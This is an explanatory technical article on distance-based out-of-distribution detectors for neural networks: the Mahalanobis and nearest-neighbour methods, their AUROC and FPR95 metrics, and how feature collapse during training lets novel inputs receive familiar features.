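# Why distance-based out-of-distribution detection fails on inputs far from the training data

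## How a distance-based detector of unfamiliar inputs is built

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs from the model's training data. A neural network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels to any image, even a medical scan or static from a broken camera, and may do so with high confidence. A detector runs beside the network and computes an unfamiliarity score for each input. If the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the input and the system takes a cautious action, called the fallback, instead of the normal one. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives calling in a human, moving to a safe state and declining to predict as examples of fallbacks.

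An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one, such as a class of object absent from training, a new kind of image, or a faulty sensor. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the second version of a benchmark for OOD detectors, gives a formal definition, which it found earlier papers lacked. It defines a distribution as OOD if some region of possible inputs contains as close to all of that distribution as we like and a vanishingly small share of the ID data. A photograph of a car is OOD for a classifier of animals, because the animal data contain no cars. In practice, benchmarks use a cruder rule, treating one dataset as ID and any dataset whose classes do not overlap with it as OOD. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still ID if "dog" is a training class, so a detector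 meant to flag dirty lenses needs a different definition of OOD.

Distance-based detectors work on a network's features, the vector of internal activations it computes for an input, usually in the last layer before the output. A small image classifier may have 512 features and a larger one 2,048. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the premise that in-distribution inputs concentrate in a typical region of this feature space and out-of-distribution inputs tend to fall farther away. Much of the appeal of these detectors is that they don't require retraining the network.

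### What "far" can mean

A person would call a photograph of a house number far from a collection of animal photographs. A measure on the raw input, such as the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images, may not match human judgment. For example, shifting a photograph of finely striped cloth by the width of one stripe changes almost every pixel, though nobody would call it a different picture. Distance in feature space differs from both because it compares only what the network has computed from the two inputs.

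Feature distance often matches human judgement better than pixel distance, because a classifier learns to ignore lighting, position and other details that do not affect the label. The same training can also discard the details that distinguish a novel input, so that clearly different inputs receive nearly identical features, a failure known as feature collapse. Because the detector measures distance only between features, an input may be far from the training data both to a human eye and in pixel distance, yet still fall in the middle of the familiar region.

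Researchers sort OOD inputs into near and far. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, call an input near when its meaning resembles that of the training classes, and far when it differs greatly in both meaning and style. Their examples are standard datasets of small images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday objects, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. For a network trained on it, CIFAR-100 is near because it has a hundred other classes of a similar kind, while SVHN is far because it consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, similarly defines near datasets as those that shift only in meaning and far datasets as those that also shift in visible style.

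Far inputs are supposed to be easy to detect. Ren and colleagues describe Mahalanobis detectors as highly effective on them and aim their fix at near inputs. Zhang and colleagues equate "near" with "hard" and "far" with "easy", reasoning that digits, textures and scenery differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level image statistics.

For their largest test, though, Zhang and colleagues' division of OOD datasets into near and far is circular. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, too varied for anyone to judge by meaning alone which other images are near it, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. This makes the far datasets easy by construction, and a set of images completely unlike the training data would have gone into the near group if the detectors did badly on it. Müller and Hein discuss tests with such images,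 plain black or single-colour pictures that the Mahalanobis detector often fails to flag.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Euclidean (straight-line) distance treats every direction in feature space alike, but training features may vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. A step of a given length can therefore be routine in one direction and unprecedented in another. The Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, corrects for this by scaling each direction by how much the data vary along it. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) turned it into a detector for neural classifiers. The basic version is built in five steps.

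1. Run every training input through the finished network and record its feature vector z.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the remainders together: Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all N training inputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together.
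4. For a new input with features z, compute (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) for every class and keep the smallest value. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.
5. Compute the same quantity for a set of held-out ID inputs, and place the threshold so that 95% of them fall below it. Flag any later input that lands above.

Many papers put a minus sign in front of the distance, so that a high score means familiar. Nothing else changes.

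The inverse matrix in step 4 is easier to understand if the distance is broken down by direction. Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. Ren and colleagues write the squared distance as the sum of l_d²/λ_d over all these directions, where λ_d is the variance along direction d and l_d is how far z lies from the class mean along it. A deviation of 1 adds 100 to the total where the variance is 0.01, but only 0.01 where the variance is 100. A clear difference in the features can therefore add little to the distance if it lies along a direction in which the training data vary a lot. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the same operation as "whitening", which means stretching and rotating the space until the training data have variance 1 in every direction, then measuring ordinary distance.

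The argument for modelling each class as a single cluster starts from the network's output layer. A softmax classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, adds a constant, and converts the results into probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that if the features of each class c had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ_c and a covariance Σ shared by all classes, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of this form, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and constant −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c, where β_c is the share of inputs in class c. They conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

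Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also separate classes with other shapes. To support the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues labelled test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the network's own accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. That is good evidence that the distance can tell the classes apart, but much weaker evidence that it can detect inputs from outside them. The squared distance expands to zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c. The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is nearest, and even perfect classification accuracy would not test it. It is also the term that grows as z moves away from all the classes.

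In the paper that introduced this approach, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, and tested the detector on house numbers from SVHN. The basic distance-based detector accepted about 45% of the house numbers as familiar, compared with 68% for a detector based on the highest softmax probability. Two additions reduced the distance-based detector's figure to about 4%. One changes each input slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, which separates ID from OOD inputs more clearly, and the other combines distances from several layers. But Lee and colleagues had tuned these additions on a validation set that included 1,000 SVHN images, and someone using the detector in practice would not know which OOD inputs to expect. When they tuned on artificially perturbed CIFAR-10 images instead, the detector accepted about 24%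 of the house numbers, even though SVHN is the standard far dataset for CIFAR-10 and should be an easy case.

Lee and colleagues found that features from earlier layers often gave better detection than those from the final layers, depending on the OOD data. Most later work still uses only the last layer before the output, but *TrustMix* (2026) computes a separate Mahalanobis distance after each block of the network and averages the distances. It reports that this gives a better signal in deeper architectures than the last layer alone.

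With d features, the covariance matrix Σ has d² entries. When it is estimated from n data points, its rank (the number of independent directions in which it registers variation) cannot exceed n − 1, so it has no inverse if n is smaller than d. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) studied this problem in chatbots that must recognise requests they were not built to handle, where a customer may supply only five examples of each kind of request. They fine-tuned a language model with 768 features on such a small set, then estimated Σ twice. A random unsupported request scored as more unfamiliar than a random supported one 85% of the time when Σ was estimated from 60 data points, and 99% of the time when it was estimated from about 30,000. The network had learned from the same five examples per class in both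 cases, so its features already contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, and the improvement came from the better covariance estimate.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix I to give (1 − α)Σ + α(tr(Σ)/d)I. Here tr(Σ)/d is the average variance per direction, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the blend. The mixture raises the smallest variances, so it always has an inverse and no direction receives an excessively large weight. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for choosing α from the data. Shrinkage also helps with large pretrained models, whose feature space may contain many directions that the task barely uses. *ReMaD* points out that dividing by the tiny variances of these directions magnifies noise. The 2018 method is still used, with shrinkage added. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution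 Object Detection* (2026) applies class means, one shared covariance and Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to the individual objects that a vision system detects in an image.

The detector assumes that each class forms one roughly elliptical cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. Networks differ in how well they fit this assumption, and their accuracy on the training task is a poor guide to the fit. Müller and Hein measured how far the spread of each class departs from the shared covariance, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. Among vision models, a version of ViT scored 0.05 and SwinV2 scored 0.26, although SwinV2 was more accurate on ImageNet (87.1% against 84.5%). The detector also worked less well with SwinV2, accepting 58% of the images in a near-OOD test set against 31% with the ViT.

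### The nearest-neighbour detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) built a detector that keeps the training features themselves as its description of what is familiar, instead of fitting a Gaussian to each class. They had run a standard statistical test on the features of each class, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption. With thousands of data points, such a test rejects even harmless departures from a Gaussian, so the result is weaker evidence against the assumption than it sounds.

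1. Compute the feature vector of every training input, divide it by its own length so that it has length 1, and store it.
2. Do the same for a new input, giving z.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from z to every stored vector, sort the distances, and take the k-th smallest.
4. Set the threshold on ID data so that about 95% of ID inputs fall below it, and flag anything above.

Held-out data matter in the last step because a training input is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. A threshold based on unmodified training scores would therefore be far too strict.

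Length normalisation divides each feature vector by its length, so that only its direction affects the distance. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Sun and colleagues consider normalisation essential to their method because ID inputs in their networks tended to have longer feature vectors, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Müller and Hein later recommended normalisation for the Mahalanobis detector, which did not originally include it.

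With k = 1, a single stray training example can make all the inputs around it look familiar. With a very large k, the search extends beyond the relevant cluster into others. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A detector that stores only a fraction of the training set should use a proportionally smaller k. Some implementations, including *Catalyst* (2026), average the distances to all k neighbours. Sun and colleagues found that this works about as well as using only the distance to the kth neighbour.

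The procedure is based on an estimate of density, meaning how closely packed the training data are around a point. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) give the estimated density at z as (k − 1)/(N·V), where N is the number of stored vectors and V is the volume of the ball around z that extends to the k-th neighbour. If the ball must be large to include k neighbours, the data are sparse around z.

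Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, putting a threshold on the k-th distance gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier of ID against OOD, with estimated densities in place of the true ones. Their theorem models OOD features as spread evenly over the parts of feature space where ID features are rare, which assumes that the network already maps unfamiliar inputs to those parts. Nearest-neighbour detection makes no assumption about the shape of the ID data, but it depends as much as the Mahalanobis detector on the features being informative.

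Distances also become less useful as the number of dimensions grows, because the nearest and farthest of a set of randomly scattered points end up at almost the same relative distance. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate this with 50,000 random points in a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that captures ten neighbours of a given point needs sides of 0.9958, so the "neighbourhood" is almost as wide as the whole space. This is a worst case, because trained features are not scattered at random and usually occupy far fewer directions than the nominal number of dimensions. But it explains why the method needs a compact feature space to work well.

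The two detectors also differ in what they store. For an ImageNet classifier with 2,048 features, the Mahalanobis detector keeps 1,000 means and one matrix, or about 6 million numbers. The other detector stores every training vector, which takes about 2.5 billion. But Sun and colleagues detected OOD images as well with a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors as with the full set. Even with the full set, their search took 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 36 for their implementation of the Mahalanobis detector. Yahiaoui and colleagues consider upkeep the greater inconvenience, because whoever runs the system must maintain a searchable index as the reference data change.

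### An example on which the two disagree

A made-up network with two features shows how much the choice of distance matters. Suppose one class has five training inputs, with features (3, 0), (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0.2) and (3, −0.2), and a second class is the same set shifted six units to the left. The class means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4, the second has variance (0.04 + 0.04)/5 = 0.016, and the two are uncorrelated, so each class forms a thin horizontal streak.

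Suppose there are two test inputs, A with features (3, 1) and B with features (5, 0). Both are closer to the first class. A is directly above that class's mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0²/0.4 + 1²/0.016 = 62.5. B is beyond the end of the streak, and its squared distance is 2²/0.4 + 0²/0.016 = 10. With k = 1 and the vectors left at their original length, the nearest-neighbour distance is 0.8 for A, whose closest training point is (3, 0.2), and 1 for B, whose closest training point is (4, 0).

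| Test input | Features | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 62.5 | 0.8 |
| B | (5, 0) | 10 | 1 |

A is much more unusual than B by Mahalanobis distance, but B is more unusual by nearest-neighbour distance. The two measures would also lead to different alarms. No training point has a squared Mahalanobis distance above 2.5 from its class mean, so A and B both stand out by that measure. But the training point (4, 0) is one unit from the nearest other training point, so by nearest-neighbour distance neither A nor B is more isolated than points already in the training set.

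Length normalisation, which scales every vector to length 1, changes the ranking again. B and the training point (4, 0) both become (1, 0), so B is at distance zero from its nearest neighbour, while A is about 0.25 from its own. The nearest-neighbour detector now ranks A as more unfamiliar than B, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and can no longer detect B. Geometry alone doesn't determine which ranking is right. The Mahalanobis ranking is better if novel inputs differ in a feature that hardly varied in training, but it plays down extreme values of a feature that varied a lot, because it divides by the variance.

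### How researchers score a detector

Nearly every paper reports AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

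In a small example, twenty ID inputs have distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of twenty OOD inputs, one has distance 5.5, four have 10.5 and fifteen have 30. A detector that accepts everything up to 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, the required 95%. It also accepts the five OOD inputs at 5.5 and 10.5, so FPR95 is 5/20, or 25%. AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one OOD and one ID input in which the OOD input has the larger distance. Here that is 5 + (4 × 10) + (15 × 20) = 345 of 400 pairs, or about 0.86.

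The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. In the example it is 5%, which follows directly from how the threshold was chosen. Setting the threshold on ID data controls the false-alarm rate, as long as ordinary inputs stay the same, but it doesn't control the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses.

The phrase "false positive" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Lee and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and *In or Out?* (2023) call ID inputs positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, as one would with a medical test, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but "FPR at 95%" is not. Under the second convention, it is the share of ID inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs.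 In the example above, the threshold would have to drop to just under 10.5, where the detector flags ten of the twenty ID inputs. Its FPR at 95% is therefore 50% under the second convention, compared with 25% under the first.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID as the positive class, some treat OOD as positive, and some never state which they use. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses "false negative rate" for the quantity that an earlier paper called a "false positive rate". The two conventions can give very different figures on real data. Talur and colleagues report both for their detector with a covariance from 60 data points, and the figures are 75% with ID as positive and 38% with OOD as positive.

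Another practical drawback of the second convention is that it sets the threshold from the OOD test data, so each OOD dataset gets its own threshold, whereas a deployed system has one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied a single threshold to ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, using a CIFAR-10 classifier. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN also accepted 4% of a set of small ImageNet pictures, 11% of a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, and 51% of SVHN house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.90.

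On average, distance-based detectors are better at detecting far inputs than near ones. Ghosal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-100 as near data and on six far datasets. The nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of 58% on near inputs and 18.5% on far ones, and the Mahalanobis detector had 88% and 45%. But performance can vary widely between far datasets. With one CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues measured a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 9% on house numbers and 84% on photographs of places, both of which Zhang and colleagues classify as far. The nearest-neighbour detector had 28% and 48%, so it did worse than Mahalanobis on house numbers and better on places, a reversal much like the one between A and B.

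The most striking failure in the same paper is with ImageNet as the training data and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the OOD data. On a standard convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector classified 97% of the photographs as familiar, with an AUROC of 0.53, and the nearest-neighbour detector classified 60% as familiar. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on the same ImageNet classes, these rates fell to 18% and 7%.

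## How training can give a novel input familiar features

The Mahalanobis detector accepted 97% of the iNaturalist photographs. The distance may have given too little weight to a difference that was present in the features, or the network may have given the photographs much the same features as ImageNet pictures. The second possibility, called feature collapse, is more serious because a better distance can't recover a difference that is missing from the features.

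### Why a classifier can drop a large difference

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A difference between two inputs affects this loss only if it changes the predicted probabilities, so the loss doesn't reward the network for recording other differences. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, and its training doesn't reward it for learning what distinguishes dogs from both.

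Suppose each input has two numbers, x1 and x2, and there are two classes, one centred at x1 = 3 and the other at x1 = −3. In both classes, x2 varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so it carries no information about the label. A network can therefore classify well by computing the single feature f(x1, x2) = x1, which gives class means of 3 and −3 in its feature space.

The input (3, 1000) has a second number 1,000 standard deviations from the training average, and its squared Mahalanobis distance on the raw inputs would be 1,000,000. But its feature is 3, exactly the mean of the first class, so its distance in feature space is 0. It scores as more typical than almost every training input, since few of those fall exactly on their class mean. The nearest-neighbour detector also fails, because many training inputs have a feature close to 3.

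Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced a version of this example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* and asked whether a detector should flag such an input at all. If x1 and x2 are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about a wildly abnormal x2. If x2 is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training data look the same in both cases, so they can't determine whether the input should be flagged. The best possible classifier for these data ignores x2, so the problem isn't a failure of training either.

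Training can preserve a difference even when the loss doesn't reward keeping it. A classifier with 512 features and ten classes computes ten weighted sums in its output layer, so at most ten directions in feature space affect its predictions. Information about x2 could survive in the other 502 without changing the loss. One common pressure against this is weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights, because a weight that carries x2 forward adds to the penalty without reducing the classification loss.

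*Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD* (2022) examines this effect when the correct output depends on only a few directions of the input. In its experiment, the first-layer weights converged towards those directions with weight decay but not without it. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, and photographs don't have a Gaussian distribution. For deeper networks, *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) describes a theory in which most layers come to use about as few dimensions as the network needs to produce the right outputs. The network in the example above needs only one.

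### What identical features rule out

A feature-based detector gives an input x the score s(f(x)), where f(x) is the input's feature vector and s is a fixed function. If two inputs x and x′ have identical features, so that f(x) = f(x′), then s(f(x)) = s(f(x′)), and the detector flags both inputs or neither, whatever its threshold. If x is ordinary and x′ is novel, the detector can't flag x′ without also raising a false alarm on x.

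The proof assumes nothing about s, so it covers every metric, including the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, with or without length normalisation. It also covers a second neural network trained on labelled examples of ID and OOD features. Li and colleagues point out that detectors based on the classifier's own confidence have the same problem, since the output layer computes its probabilities from these features.

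A score can avoid this limit only by using other information, such as the raw input, an earlier layer or a different network. If each layer uses only the previous layer's output, two inputs with the same activations at one layer have the same activations at every later layer. Later layers can also give the same activations to inputs whose activations differed earlier. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues often got better detection from earlier layers than from the final ones.

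The same reasoning applies to whole datasets. If a set of OOD inputs had the same distribution of features as the ID inputs, any detector that accepted 95% of the ID inputs would also accept 95% of the OOD inputs, and its AUROC would be 0.5. If the distributions differ, let δ be the largest difference, over all regions of feature space, between the shares of ID and OOD inputs that fall in a region. A detector that accepts 95% of the ID inputs then accepts at least 95% − δ of the OOD inputs.

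The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 0.53 on iNaturalist is about what complete feature collapse would produce. But on the same network the nearest-neighbour detector accepted only 60% of the photographs, so by this bound δ is at least 35 percentage points. The features of many photographs must have differed from those of ImageNet pictures in a way that the Mahalanobis distance did not capture. Chance-level performance by one detector therefore does not show that the features have collapsed.

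### Exact and near collapse

The proof requires the features to match exactly. If they match only approximately, a sensitive enough score might still separate the inputs, depending on where the features differ.

Suppose that the network in the example keeps a trace of x2 in its only feature, which becomes x1 + 0.001·x2, and that x1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The input (3, 1000) then has a feature value of 4, which is two standard deviations from the class mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4. The 95% threshold for a Gaussian class is 3.84, so the detector only just flags this input despite its extreme x2 value. The input (3, 500) has a squared distance of 1 and is not flagged.

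If the network instead keeps the trace as a separate feature, giving (x1, 0.001·x2), the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.001 in training. The Mahalanobis distance divides by this standard deviation, so the squared distance of (3, 1000) returns to 1,000,000. Euclidean distance puts the same input one unit from the class mean, no farther than an input with an ordinary x2 and x1 = 4. The trace of x2 can therefore be enough for a Mahalanobis detector to flag the input but not for a Euclidean one.

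Image classifiers inevitably give some different images exactly the same features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and if we treat those values as continuous, no continuous function can reduce them to 2,048 features without such collisions. The colliding images may not include any that a camera would produce.

Language models are different because their inputs are sequences of discrete symbols. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves a result about decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and underlie most chatbots. Such a model almost surely gives any two different prompts different features at the last token, the final unit of text in the prompt. For a fixed pair of prompts, the squared distance between their features is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Since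 this distance is not zero for all weights, it can be zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Random initial weights fall outside that set with probability one, and a finite number of ordinary training steps does not move them into it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. The proof has exceptions, such as rounding the activations to a coarse set of values, but exact collapse is unlikely to explain why a distance-based detector fails on a language model. Near collapse remains possible because the theorem sets no minimum distance between the features of two prompts. A detector needs the features of unfamiliar prompts to be far from those of familiar ones, not just different from them.

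Experiments on image classifiers also suggest that training usually reduces information irrelevant to the task without removing it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that combined a shape, a texture and a colour at random, and trained networks to classify them by one of these properties. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the other two properties from its activations. In both network designs they tested, the linear classifier was less accurate than it was on an untrained network, but more accurate than chance (one in seven).

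The linear classifier was trained on labelled examples of the property, which a distance-based detector does not have, so the surviving information may be of little use for detection. Training can also suppress properties that predict the label. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks mainly encoded colour. In some layers of one network design, shape was harder to decode after training than before.

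### From excessive invariance to feature collapse

Research on this problem began with classification errors. By 2018, researchers had written extensively about adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that alter a classifier's answer although a person sees no difference. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to the opposite failure, in which an image's content changes completely but the network's response stays the same. The paper found that images with very different content can receive identical scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

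They traced this "excessive invariance" partly to cross-entropy, which pushes the class scores to carry information about the label. Once the scores predict the label well, using further evidence about the class does little to reduce the loss. A network that can recognise zebras by their stripes gains little from also representing their legs.

A network can classify accurately and still keep the information it doesn't use for classification. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its full output. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a standard ResNet-18 and 24.7% for the larger ResNet-50. The class scores were only part of its output, and the rest held what the classifier ignored. Also, a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 class scores can give two inputs the same scores but different features. The ImageNet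 result is therefore a more direct problem for detectors based on softmax confidence than for distance-based ones.

The term "feature collapse" comes from the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, who used it for the mapping of OOD inputs to ID features. (Neural collapse is a different phenomenon, in which each class's training features shrink towards one point.) Their classifier assigns each input to the nearest of several class centres in feature space and uses the distance to that centre to measure its uncertainty. Training pulls each example towards the centre of its own class and away from the others, but does not determine where inputs unlike the training data end up. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the model without further constraints was highly certain in some regions far from any training point, so training on distances was not enough to make them reliable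 for novel inputs.

### A training objective that rewards collapse

A year later, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues argued in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) that a training method called deep kernel learning rewards collapse. The method builds on the Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for a new input from the outputs of similar training inputs. A kernel function measures similarity. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The model's uncertainty is high when a new input resembles nothing in the training data. Deep kernel learning applies the kernel to a neural network's features and trains the network together with the Gaussian process, so the model's uncertainty depends on distance in feature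 space.

Their demonstration uses two classes that form round blobs in a plane, together with a grid of unrelated points. One of these points, marked with a star, lies far from both blobs. An unconstrained network maps the whole plane onto a single line, which places the star on top of the features of one class. Position along a line is enough to separate the two blobs, so the features collapse as in the x1 example, but here the collapse results from training. A network constrained to preserve distances keeps the star apart from both classes.

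The explanation lies in the training objective, the log marginal likelihood, which training tries to make as large as possible:

log p(y) = −½ log|K + σ²I| − ½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y + constant

Here y lists the training outputs, K contains the similarity between every pair of training inputs, σ² is the noise variance, and the vertical bars denote a determinant. The first term is called the complexity penalty and the second is called the data fit. If two training inputs have nearly the same features, two rows of K are nearly the same and the determinant of K is close to zero. Its logarithm is then a large negative number, and the minus sign in front makes the first term a reward instead of a penalty.

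Two training inputs are enough to show the effect. If their similarity is r and σ² = 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − r², which falls from 1.02 at r = 0 to 0.04 at r = 0.99. The table gives the resulting value of the objective, without the constant.

| Outputs of the two inputs | Dissimilar features (r = 0) | Nearly identical features (r = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Same (1 and 1) | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| Opposite (1 and −1) | −1.0 | −48.4 |

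Moving the features of the two inputs closer together improves the objective when their outputs agree and makes it much worse when they conflict. Training can therefore improve the objective by removing differences that don't affect the output, such as x2 in the earlier example. The objective grows without limit as the noise approaches zero and the features of two inputs with the same output merge.

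The argument extends work by Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They showed that if the model can also learn the kernel's overall scale, the data-fit term always equals −N/2 at the optimum, where N is the number of training points. Any difference in the objective between two fully trained models must then come from the complexity penalty, so they concluded that training would tend to make all the points similar. In a test with 200 data points, the data fit settled near −100 in five runs, as predicted. They plotted the learned kernel's similarities for two inputs, and for both the values were close to 1 across the whole range of the data.

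Wilson (a co-developer of deep kernel learning), Hu and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They point out that the data fit is constant only because the best scale changes with the kernel and the data. Substituting the formula for that scale into the complexity penalty brings a second data-fit term back into the objective. They add that the original argument would apply equally to a simple kernel, which could make all inputs similar with a huge length scale, yet fitted length scales do not become particularly large in practice.

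Their algebra is right, and it rules out the claim that the objective favours merging all points regardless of output. In the two-input example, learning the scale raises the bottom-right entry from −48.4 to −3.3, which is still worse than −1.0. But the objective resists merging inputs only when their outputs differ, so it does not preserve a difference that is irrelevant to the output, which may be the only difference between a novel input and a familiar one. The objection is stronger against the claim about overfitting than against the claim about feature collapse.

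A separate gap in the 2021 argument is that its mathematics does not directly cover inputs outside the training set. K contains only training inputs, so the determinant rewards merging only those. Extending the argument to other inputs requires assuming that a network that ignores x2 within the training range will also ignore it at 1,000. The two-blob demonstration shows that this can happen, but does not prove that it must.

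Results on real images are also mixed. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel methods on CIFAR-10 without constraints and tested how well each could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. One had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The other had nearly the same accuracy and an AUROC of 0.876. An objective that rewards collapse evidently doesn't always produce the same amount of it. With constraints, both methods reached an AUROC of about 0.96, but they also used a different network architecture, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraints alone.

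### What carries over to ordinary classifiers

Most distance-based detectors run on ordinary softmax classifiers, whose cross-entropy loss contains no determinant. Ober and colleagues explain that cross-entropy falls almost to zero when the classes are easy to separate, whereas the complexity penalty in deep kernel learning can keep falling as points move together. The explicit reward for merging inputs is therefore specific to deep kernel learning. But training still doesn't reward ordinary classifiers for preserving x2, and the limit on scores computed from identical features applies fully to them.

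Ordinary classifiers also show signs of collapse in practice. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, including some deliberately ambiguous ones, and tested them on pictures of clothing. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and used these Gaussians to compute the density of training features around each test input. For two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the densities for digits and clothing overlapped, even though people can easily tell the two kinds of image apart.

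The overlap is weaker evidence of collapse than it appears, because a density reduces the feature vector to one number. Clothing and digits could have different features and still receive similar densities, much as the Mahalanobis distance missed iNaturalist photographs whose features were distinguishable. Li and colleagues examined the features more closely and found that a small classifier trained without dogs placed them among its cats. The risk should be greatest when the training data require a network to keep little information, as *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues for networks trained on a single kind of image.

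## Why narrow training data and fine-tuning make the loss worse

A network that classifies colon tissue may be trained only on microscope slides. The colours and textures that distinguish slides from other images appear in every class, so they don't help separate tissue types, and training may discard information about them. A handwritten digit lacks these colours and textures, but the network's features may not reflect this.

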